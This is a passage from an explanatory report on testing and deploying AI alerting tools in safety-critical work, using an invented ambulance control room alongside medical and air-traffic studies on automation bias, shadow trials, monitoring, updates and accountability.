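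That second reader may explain part of the difference from Copenhagen, because a high score brought in another radiologist automatically and so the benefit did not depend entirely on someone choosing to take advice. Sánchez suggests another reason, which no trial has tested. AI may help most when it points to something the user can check easily. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot, while a dispatcher has to interrupt a frightened caller to check an alert.

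AI does not help in every mammography experiment. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They also raised far fewer false alarms, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. In the original routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had read the same mammograms with 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Radiologists evidently read differently when half the cases are cancers, so a test with an artificial mix of cases can misrepresent routine work.

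### What hundreds of experiments have in common

Most studies of people working with AI are laboratory experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It measured effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

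The better scenario for the invented room shows the same pattern. Handlers with the tool recognise 1,692 arrests, more than the 1,600 they recognise without it but slightly fewer than the 1,700 the tool flags.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations outperformed the person alone when the person was the better partner (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). People who are better at a task are probably also better at telling when advice about it is wrong.

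The earlier analysis covered mostly traditional AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data, and found similar results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this comparison was exploratory and the studies also differed in other ways.

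These averages cannot predict what will happen in one control room, because results varied widely between experiments. But they are a reason to test the person alone, the algorithm alone and the two together. An operator that measures only the person with and without the algorithm may see an improvement but miss that the algorithm alone would have done better. The operator may still have good reasons not to let the algorithm act alone, but it should know how much performance it is giving up.

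### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Sánchez describes experiments on both forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and assuming nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert. In an experiment on the first form, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

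The second experiment is more worrying for an alerting tool. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. This means that with the AI they missed about 45% of those they would otherwise have caught, which is close to the *d* of one half in the bad scenario for the invented ambulance room. The study was small, and in both experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a good product would be. The experiments show that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

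People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from both the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The dispatchers in Copenhagen also seem to have rejected correct advice. Training staff only to distrust the algorithm could therefore make an operator's results worse.

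Who takes part in an experiment affects the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without such evidence used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Results from online workers are a poor guide to how call handlers will behave, although the radiologists' results show that experts can show automation bias too.

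*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real care that looked for signs of doctors copying AI assessments and found none. Doctors' clinical notes were practically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had helped with the consultation. This is encouraging, but the notes would also have looked the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot altogether.

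Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. Making it easier to disagree might help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If a handler can accept an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to dismiss it, the form will discourage disagreement.

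### Do explanations and displayed uncertainty help?

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help users spot bad advice, as designers often hope. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation than from AI that did not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

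Both findings can be true. If an explanation simply makes people follow advice more often, their average performance will improve as long as the advice is mostly right, but they will do worse when it is wrong. An operator should therefore measure the effect of explanations separately for correct and incorrect advice.

Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and may not reflect how the model reached it. An explanation is more useful if the user can check it against the facts of the case. The handler in the invented room can ask the caller more about an explanation such as "The caller described gasping", which isn't possible with a chart of the model's internal weightings. But an explanation attached to an alert cannot help with the 300 arrests that trigger no alert.

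Another approach is to show users when the algorithm is unsure, or to withhold doubtful predictions altogether. Simulations of this approach usually assume that, when the algorithm withholds a prediction, people decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They handled the first three without AI. For the other six, an AI model estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians, roughly, saw every estimate. For the rest, the researchers replaced the wrong estimates, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model "defers to you". On the affected conditions, the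 results were:

| Jabbour and colleagues | No AI | Estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the estimates prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken "defers to you" as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Familiarity may help, but the experienced group also differed in other ways, such as including more physicians.

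The researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong estimate. A real system would have to predict which of its estimates were wrong, and would still show some wrong ones. In the invented room, a message such as "unable to assess this call" would be more honest than an empty screen, but handlers might read it as "probably not an arrest". The room's staff should test the message before relying on it.

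### When the algorithm beats the expert

Human review is harder to justify as a safeguard when the algorithm is much more accurate than the reviewer. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. An earlier paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains the method, in which the system or a physician works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time on 304 very difficult cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

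The physicians worked alone, without the specialist colleagues they might normally consult, and the cases were simulated. More importantly for an operator, the study compared the system with physicians but did not measure what happens when a physician reviews the system's diagnosis. Microsoft's planned hospital study will also compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

Sánchez describes an older trial that did test the combination. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 gave the physicians almost no benefit, even though the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which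 GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

A short calculation shows when review improves accuracy. Let *A* be the share of cases the algorithm gets right, *c* the share of those correct answers that a reviewer wrongly overturns, and *w* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer puts right. Review helps when:

(1 − *A*) × *w* > *A* × *c*

With an accuracy of 83%, MAI-DxO gives nearly five correct answers for every wrong one. A reviewer who overturns 5% of the correct answers must fix more than 24% of the wrong ones to improve overall accuracy. If the algorithm's accuracy rises to 95%, the same reviewer must fix more than 95% of the wrong answers. A reviewer who works in the same way throughout could therefore improve the results of one version of an algorithm and worsen those of the next.

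This treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a reviewer who prevents one fatal dose may be worth having even if they make several minor decisions worse. A reviewer at the bedside may also notice something that never reached the algorithm. Neither argument justifies letting reviewers overrule a stronger algorithm on a hunch. The operator could ask them to intervene when they have information the algorithm lacks, or when it recommends something from an agreed list of dangerous actions, such as the one Festor and colleagues drew up for sepsis treatment. The operator should then test whether review under those rules beats the algorithm alone. If it doesn't, the reviewer delays decisions and makes them look safer without improving them.

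### Designing the test

The US defence department's DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect in December 2024, requires testers to evaluate an AI model as part of the whole system, including the people who use it. They must consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it moves outside its expected performance, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Every test plan needs a strategy for evaluating people and machines as a team. As in AMLAS, testers must use data that developers have never seen, and the manual also requires these data to allow for erroneous inputs. The manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, and it leaves testers to define how much testing is enough.

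The participants in the invented ambulance room should be its own handlers, including new staff and people who work nights, and not only enthusiasts who volunteer. Actors can play the callers, using scripts based on real recordings, because a recorded caller cannot answer a handler's questions. Handlers should have their usual screens, paperwork and interruptions. The test should cover busy and quiet periods, since it is unclear how workload will affect handlers' reliance on the algorithm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, reports that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

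Testers should plant errors in simulations, never in live calls. These should include false alerts, cardiac arrests that the tool misses, and a period when it stops working without warning. Handlers should know that the tool makes mistakes, as they would after normal training, but not which calls contain them. They also need time to get used to the tool at its ordinary accuracy, because people who are new to it may be unusually suspicious.

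The mix of calls is the hardest part to make realistic. At the natural rate, 200 arrests would come with 19,800 other calls, so the test has to contain a higher proportion of arrests than real life. Testers can still match the proportion of alerts that are correct in service, which is about 22%. If the test includes 100 arrests that the tool flags, it also needs about 350 false alerts, making 15 alerts for each of 30 handlers. If most alerts in the test were correct, handlers would learn to accept them and the test would overestimate *a*.

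For each script, testers should randomly assign some handlers to use the tool and others to work without it, as they do now. Without that comparison, testers cannot tell whether a handler missed an arrest because the tool showed nothing or would have missed it anyway. They can also score the tool alone on the same calls with almost no extra work.

*What is Human in Judgment?* sorts decisions by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it. The control room can use the same scheme if it treats an empty screen as advice that the call is not an arrest:

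| Tool's output | Handler goes along with it | Handler goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | Correct use | Incorrect override |
| False alert | Automation bias | Correct override |
| No alert, no arrest | Correct use | Incorrect override |
| No alert, but an arrest | Possible automation bias | Correct override |

An override rate alone would be misleading, because handlers who dismiss 78% of alerts might be dismissing exactly the false ones or dismissing alerts at random. Testers should report correct and incorrect overrides separately, along with how long handlers take to recognise a cardiac arrest and how many ambulances they send unnecessarily.

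For *a* and *d*, the most informative scripts come from the 240 arrests a year that only the tool catches and the 140 that only handlers catch. For each kind of call, comparing 100 decisions by handlers with the tool and 100 without it gives each estimate a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. The margin will be wider if handlers share scripts, because their decisions on the same script are not fully independent. A sample of this size is enough to tell the invented room's good scenario from its bad one, but not to detect a small benefit.

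Before the test, the operator should write down what result would stop the project, just as Jabbour and colleagues recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. A poor result may also show what to fix. If *a* is low, the operator could raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, or display a reason for each alert that handlers can check with the caller. If *d* is high, more accurate alerts could make matters worse, because handlers might trust an empty screen even more. The operator could instead require handlers to ask every caller whether the patient is awake and breathing normally before they look at the tool's output.

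## Shadow trials, staged release and monitoring

Simulated calls contain only the problems that testers thought of. To find others, an operator can run the algorithm on live data without showing anyone its output, then release it to a few staff at a time, and keep monitoring it once everyone has it.

### Running a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, also called a silent trial, the algorithm processes live data, but the people who could act on its output do not see it. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one in healthcare. Nearly all the trials reported the usual accuracy measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against clinical findings on site.

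The invented ambulance control room could run its trial in five steps:

1. Fix the rules. The room admits the tool only if it has met its targets on recordings and in simulation. It then fixes the software version, the alert threshold and the criteria for passing before the first call.
2. Connect the live inputs. The tool receives each call as the handler hears it, over a one-way link, so a fault in the tool cannot disturb the telephones.
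3. Hide the outputs. The system stores every probability and alert with the time, and nobody handling calls can see them.
4. Agree the truth. Reviewers who cannot see the tool's output match each call to the crew's findings. They also check a random sample of calls to which no ambulance went.
5. Compare the results with the criteria, then release the tool, extend the trial or stop.

A shadow trial should count only the alerts that staff would have received. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to staff for a while to avoid overloading them. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* accounted for this, the AUC of Epic's model fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. This was probably because early false alerts had muted later ones, closer to the onset of sepsis.

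A trial must run for longer when the outcome is rare or the model predicts far ahead, as *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out. Three months would give the invented room about 50,000 calls and 500 arrests, enough for criteria like these:

| Invented example | To pass after three months |
|---|---|
| Arrests flagged | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% |
| False alerts | At most 3% of other calls |
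| Delay | At least half of correct alerts within 45 seconds |
| Outages | Tool processes at least 99% of calls |

The tool in the Copenhagen trial, which processed about 75% of calls, would have failed the last of these. To pass the first, the invented tool must flag at least 418 of 500 arrests. If its true sensitivity is 85%, it will fall short by chance about one time in six. The team running the trial should therefore decide beforehand what to do after a near miss, because a team that keeps extending a trial until the figures look good will eventually pass a poor tool.

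Hiding the output also means that, over three months, nobody would act on the tool's alerts for about 60 arrests that handlers miss. This is defensible only while it is unclear whether showing the alerts would help, so the trial should last no longer than the criteria require.

### A shadow trial in a children's hospital

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a well-documented shadow trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN uses 550 items from a child's health record to predict a critical deterioration, such as a cardiac arrest or an unplanned intubation. For 90 days from 7 January 2026, it recalculated the risk every half hour for patients in intensive care. Before the trial, the researchers fixed the alert threshold at the level that caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022.

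They compared the hidden alerts with an existing rule-based warning tool and with the twice-daily huddles in which staff name the patients they are most worried about. The 1,005 patients had 99 events that counted:

| Philadelphia trial | P-WIN, hidden | Existing tool | Staff huddles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Events with an alert 1 to 24 hours before | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Alerts followed by an event in that time | 4% | 3% | 10% |
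| Alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not given |

The 95% interval for P-WIN's 73% is 64% to 81%, so its performance may not have changed since the earlier test. It did best on children who had been in the unit for some time. The events it missed came a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it caught.

P-WIN caught nearly twice as many events as the existing tool, but it raised nearly twice as many alerts, and about 24 in every 25 were not followed by an event within a day. The comparison with the huddles is rough because staff were looking for a wider range of risks and may have prevented some of the events they foresaw. The trial did not test whether any child would have done better if staff had seen the alerts.

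### What else a shadow trial can and cannot find

Small shadow trials can find serious faults. Before testing a sepsis algorithm at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026), in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, ran it silently on 25 cases and worked out the answers separately. In four cases, the records system had replaced missing vital signs with zeros, and the algorithm classified the patients anyway. The team made the system reject incomplete records, and the results for the next 25 cases were all correct.

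Performance may also fall when a system moves from past records to live ones. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a language-model system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for current side effects on past notes but between 0.72 and 0.79 over three months of silent use. The two tests did not score exactly the same tasks, but the researchers attributed the fall to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

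A shadow trial can also help an operator choose settings. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a tool silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester to see how many it would mark as urgent. It marked 11%, 22% and 38% at three different settings. On 1,282 X-rays from patients with known lung cancer, it caught 91%, 96% and 97% at the same settings. The doctors chose the middle setting because the widest would have caught only 18 more of the known cancers.

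Bramley and colleagues did not check which patients in the live group had cancer, and assumed a rate of 1%. Radiologists had also already reported an abnormality for each of the known cancers. The study therefore predicts the number of urgent X-rays well, but cannot show whether the tool finds cancers that radiologists miss.

*High Time for Pathology AI* includes accuracy on incoming cases, delays and technical faults in its list of what a silent trial can assess. A silent trial cannot directly show whether staff will save time or change their decisions. In the invented room, it does not measure *a*, the share of useful alerts that handlers act on, or *d*, the share of arrests that they drop because no alert appears.

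Shadow trials are harder to interpret when following the advice would change what happens next. Karp and Iannotta, writing in *Aerospace America*, describe a trial that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, and its partners planned for 2026. Live flight data would flow one way into a simulated copy of the airspace, where an AI agent would direct the simulated aircraft while human controllers directed the real ones. The team needs the simulation because, once the agent turns an aircraft that the controller leaves alone, the real flight no longer shows what would have followed from the agent's decision. The simulation's accuracy therefore limits how reliable the results can be.

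CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* reports that, in earlier tests in the same project, developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with a trainee controllers' exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed.

### Releasing the tool in stages

Once a tool passes its shadow trial, the operator can limit the damage from any remaining fault by releasing it in stages. One way is to release it site by site. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to do this with a system that predicts traffic flow, starting in Washington, DC, in September and spreading gradually across the country, according to TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week* (2026). The operator can also release a tool by shift, perhaps starting on weekdays when engineers are at hand, or by task, such as showing alerts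 only on calls about someone who has collapsed.

Software companies often send a small, random share of traffic to a new version and compare the results, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls a canary release. This would work badly in a control room, because if the tool ran on one call in ten, handlers could not tell whether an empty screen meant that it had found nothing or that it was not running. Switching the tool on for a whole team, and showing on screen that it is running, avoids this confusion.

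Staggered release can also show whether the tool helps. Suppose the invented room has four teams and draws lots for the order in which they start using the tool. Before release, every team recognises 80% of cardiac arrests. Six months later, the two teams with the tool recognise 84% and the two without it recognise 82%. The tool's contribution is therefore about 2 percentage points, because the teams without it also improved by 2 points, perhaps after a public campaign about cardiac arrest. A before-and-after comparison of only the teams with the tool would have overstated the gain as 4 points.

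Researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. Drawing lots matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the keenest team. Handlers should also stay in one team during the trial, or they will take habits learned with the tool into shifts without it.

A trial in one room may still be too small to give a clear answer. If teams with the tool handle 1,000 arrests and teams without it handle another 1,000, the margin of error on the difference is at least 3.5 percentage points. A trial of that size could detect the 4.6-point gain in the simulation's good scenario, but not the 1.1-point loss in its bad one. Neighbouring services could join the trial to narrow the margin.

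Another option is to keep a randomly chosen group of patients without alerts for as long as the benefit is uncertain. An algorithm at Emory identifies sepsis patients who may do better with a different intravenous fluid. The records system randomly assigned 1,030 of them to a group whose doctors get an alert when they order the usual fluid, and 982 to a group whose doctors get no alert. Because both groups are in the same hospitals at the same time, a general change in care should affect them equally.

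### Monitoring after release

Drift is a change in the data or the setting after release that makes earlier test results unreliable. There is little research on detecting it in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of how clinical AI performs or is overseen after development, and only some of these covered live monitoring. It concluded that monitoring was more useful when tied to a way of correcting the problem.

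The quickest checks are of inputs, because they do not require knowing the correct answer for each call. The invented room could track call length, sound quality, language and the share of calls with missing data. The effect of a new telephone system might show up in these figures within a day. An unusual figure is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean that accuracy has fallen, and accuracy can also fall while inputs look normal.

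A lack of alerts can reveal an outage. At 21 alerts a day, an eight-hour shift without any would happen by chance about once a year if calls arrived evenly through the day. The tool could also send a regular signal confirming that it is processing calls, and the signal's absence would reveal an outage within minutes. Handlers should be able to see this signal.

Doctors at Emory cancelled or dismissed 26.3% of 1,378 alerts. An override rate like this does not show by itself whether staff were right, but an extreme rate is a warning. In the invented room, where 78% of alerts are false, an override rate of 40% would mean that handlers were acting on many false alerts, and a rate of 95% would mean that they were ignoring real ones.

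Accuracy has to wait for the crews' findings. The room has about 167 arrests a month, and the share that the tool flags will vary by chance even if nothing is wrong. The standard error measures this variation:

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 167) ≈ 2.8 percentage points

A common choice is to set the lower alarm limit three standard errors below the expected value, which puts the limit close to 77% here. A false alarm would then occur only once every few decades. If sensitivity fell to 75%, the first month's figure would have about a seven in ten chance of being below the limit. If sensitivity fell to 80%, that chance would be only about one in seven, and the fall would have a better than one-in-three chance of going unnoticed for six months. In that time, the tool would miss about 50 arrests that it would have flagged before.

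Adding a warning limit at two standard errors, or about 79.5%, would catch a fall to 80% in about four months out of ten, but would also raise a false alarm every three or four years. Combining three months of data under the original rule would catch the same fall slightly more than half the time. Monthly figures are nearly useless for small groups. Callers who speak English as a second language, for example, account for about eight arrests a month, so their monthly figure would have to fall below about 34% to breach a three-standard-error limit.

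Each limit needs an action and a named person to carry it out. The Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part three* recommends thresholds, based on how much risk the operator can tolerate, that trigger an investigation, retraining or temporary suspension. In the invented room, a figure under the warning limit could lead to a review of that month's missed arrests, and one under the alarm limit could suspend the tool. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* adds that an operator should suspend a system when its required inputs are unavailable.

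Statistics can miss rare failures, and serious failures need a response before a pattern appears. A single alert shown to the wrong handler should start an investigation the same day. Handlers therefore need a quick way to report incidents, including near misses in which they caught the mistake themselves.

### When good advice looks like a false alarm

If an alert leads staff to prevent the event it predicted, a simple monitoring system will count the alert as false, so the algorithm will appear to perform worse as staff get better at responding.

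Suppose the invented room adds a second tool, which predicts which patients waiting for an ambulance will have a cardiac arrest before it arrives. In a month it flags 100 patients, of whom 20 would have an arrest if nobody acted. Another five have an arrest without an alert. Handlers then move the flagged patients up the queue and prevent 10 of the 20 arrests:

| Invented example | Nobody acts on alerts | Handlers act and prevent 10 arrests |
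|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts followed by an arrest | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Arrests that the tool had flagged | 20 of 25 (80%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| All arrests | 25 | 15 |

Both accuracy measures get worse even though the tool is working as intended. If the supplier retrained it on these records, the new version could learn that the 10 rescued patients were safe and stop flagging people like them.

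A shadow trial mostly avoids this problem because nobody sees the alerts, but staff may still help some of the same people for other reasons. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that secretly listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, 22 of whom used homelessness services over the next year. Twelve of the 100 received help with rent under the existing system, and if that help kept any of them housed, the model's correct predictions about those people counted as errors.

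The cleanest remedy is to compare outcomes between randomly assigned groups with and without alerts, or between teams that receive the tool at different times. The result that matters is then the number of arrests, in the last row of the table. *AI as an intervention* also argues for judging an AI tool by its effect on patients. Once the tool has been shown to help, withholding alerts becomes hard to justify. Reviewers can instead take a sample of alerts and, without knowing the outcomes, judge whether each patient was in danger at the time. Reviewing only the alerts that staff ignored is less reliable, because staff tend to ignore the least convincing ones.

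The room's original tool largely avoids this problem because it detects arrests that have already happened. But chest compressions occasionally revive a patient before the crew arrives, and the crew may then record no arrest. Reviewers should also listen to the recordings of those calls.

### Supplier updates and what to retest

Months of evidence about a tool may no longer apply after an update. A new version might flag 86% of arrests, up from 85%, by catching 60 a year that the old version missed while missing 40 that the old version caught. If handlers had come to depend on the tool for those 40, the update could do more harm than the operator would expect from the overall rate. The operator should run both versions on the same calls and examine every arrest on which they differ.

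It should then run the new version in shadow while the old one remains live. In experiments on upgraded software components for robots and similar agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests accounted for 60% of the faults detected, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow running. How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the invented room retests |
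|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | Recorded calls, shadow trial, then staged release; handlers too if alerts look or behave differently |
| New alert threshold | Missed arrests and false alerts on stored results, then handlers' responses |
| New screen or wording | Handlers in simulation |
| New telephone system | Recorded or staged calls on the new system, then a shadow trial |

Language models need more attention because their behaviour can change for several reasons. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that suppliers release new versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents a model draws on change. It suggests shadow running for high-risk uses, followed by limited release with stopping criteria fixed in advance. An operator using a model over the internet should insist on a named version, because otherwise the supplier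 may replace the model without the operator knowing.

US medical device law lets the FDA authorise some updates in advance. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan for AI should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

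These plans let manufacturers retrain a model without repeating the full process each time, but a manufacturer's tests may not include calls like those in a particular control room. An operator therefore needs its own rights in the contract, such as notice of each update, time to test it and a way to go back to the old version. Even large buyers may lack these rights. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that JSP 936 requires monitoring and continued assurance whenever a model changes, but that this requirement has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

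### Withdrawal, fallback and lost skill

An operator must be able to switch the tool off at any hour. In the invented room, the duty supervisor should have the authority to do this without asking the supplier or a senior manager. Going back to the previous version helps if an update caused the fault, but not if the audio feed is broken. In that case, the room must fall back on having enough handlers who can recognise an arrest unaided. If managers cut staff because the tool saved time, switching it off could leave calls unanswered.

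Users' own skill is harder to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

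The doctors may have become less attentive when working without AI, but the study was observational and cannot establish the cause. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also nearly doubled, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. All 19 doctors were highly experienced, so the results may not apply to trainees, and three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

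A control room can measure the same risk by running a random tenth of shifts without the tool. Over a year, these shifts would include about 200 arrests, enough to estimate handlers' unaided recognition rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. They would also give handlers practice and allow a continuing comparison with shifts that use the tool. If the tool adds 92 recognised arrests a year, as in the good scenario, about nine fewer would be recognised because of the shifts without it. Regular simulated calls without the tool would put no patients at risk, but handlers might listen more carefully when they know a call is a test.

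## Making the case: who must be satisfied, and with what evidence

By the end of its shadow trial, the invented ambulance control room would have results from recorded calls, simulations and three months of live calls. Few of the people who must approve or use the tool would read them all. An assurance case turns the results into an argument, but handlers, managers and regulators make different decisions, so they need different parts of the evidence.

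### What each person needs to know

Handlers mainly want to know whether the tool works on calls like theirs, when it fails and whether they may overrule it. They could read on one page that about one alert in five is for a real arrest, that the tool misses 15% of arrests, that its results for second-language callers are too uncertain to rely on, and that they don't need permission to dismiss an alert. They would probably learn more from a few recordings of arrests the tool missed than from a precise sensitivity figure.

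In interviews for *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni et al., 2019), intensive-care and emergency clinicians said they wanted to see which facts about the patient had led to a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement, and to know when the model was likely to be wrong. Ambulance services have a further reason for caution, because staff on the telephone cannot see the patient. Digital leaders from the Welsh and northern English services told The Independent that AI had huge potential for their work, but they also gave a strong warning about safety.

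The accountable manager needs a statement of residual risk, the risk that remains with every safeguard in place. In the simulation's good scenario, 308 of the year's 2,000 arrests would still go unrecognised, compared with 400 today. The tool and the handlers both miss 160, and handlers ignore correct alerts on another 120. In the remaining 28, the handler would have recognised the arrest unaided but is wrongly reassured when the tool gives no alert. The manager should know about these 28 patients before signing, because the tool would leave them worse off.

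The manager should also see how uncertain the total is. If the estimates of how handlers respond to alerts and to empty screens were both 14 percentage points too optimistic, about 361 arrests would go unrecognised, which is still better than 400.

A regulator may never visit the control room, so it needs evidence that outsiders can check, including a precise statement of the intended use, tests that match that use, and a plan for controlling changes. An insurer is likely to care more about past incidents, how the contract divides liability, and whether staff follow the conditions in the assurance case, though little has been published on what insurers demand. The buyer needs evidence earliest, while it can still choose another product.

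### What people say and what they do

In 2025 the UK's medical devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a National Commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 761 people and organisations answered its call for evidence, and 73% of them disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Respondents chose to take part, so they may have been more worried or better informed than most.

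The Commission's research partner also held workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and considered human oversight essential. In MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the president of the Royal College of Radiologists predicts that better monitoring will give doctors the confidence to use AI tools. He may be right, but neither his prediction nor the workshop participants' opinions can show what doctors will do.

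Studies of behaviour are less encouraging. For example, many of the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues seem to have misread "defers to you", even though they had confirmed that they understood it.

How a tool fits into existing work may matter as much as the evidence for it. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023), in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, cite a study by Elish and Watkins of a hospital that introduced a sepsis-warning system. The system disrupted care and upset established hierarchies, and staff had to repair the damage before it could work.

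It is hard to find experiments that show an operator's test results to only some staff and then compare how the two groups use the tool. The invented room could run one within its simulation by giving half of its 30 handlers the one-page summary and the recordings of missed arrests beforehand. If those handlers miss fewer arrests than the others when the screen is empty, the page is useful. If they only say they trust the tool more, the page may have made their reliance on it worse.

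### Who answers for the remaining risk

Suppose one of the 28 patients dies after the tool gives no alert and the handler makes a mistake. Both contributed to the death, but neither fully explains it. The supplier chose the training data, a manager set the rota, and somebody accepted the rate of missed cardiac arrests.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, separate several meanings of "responsible" that people tend to confuse after an accident. The tool can be causally responsible, meaning that it contributed to the accident, but only people and organisations can be morally responsible, which the researchers take to mean owing an explanation for what they did. They also distinguish role responsibility, which covers the duties that come with a job, from legal liability, which covers compensation and punishment.

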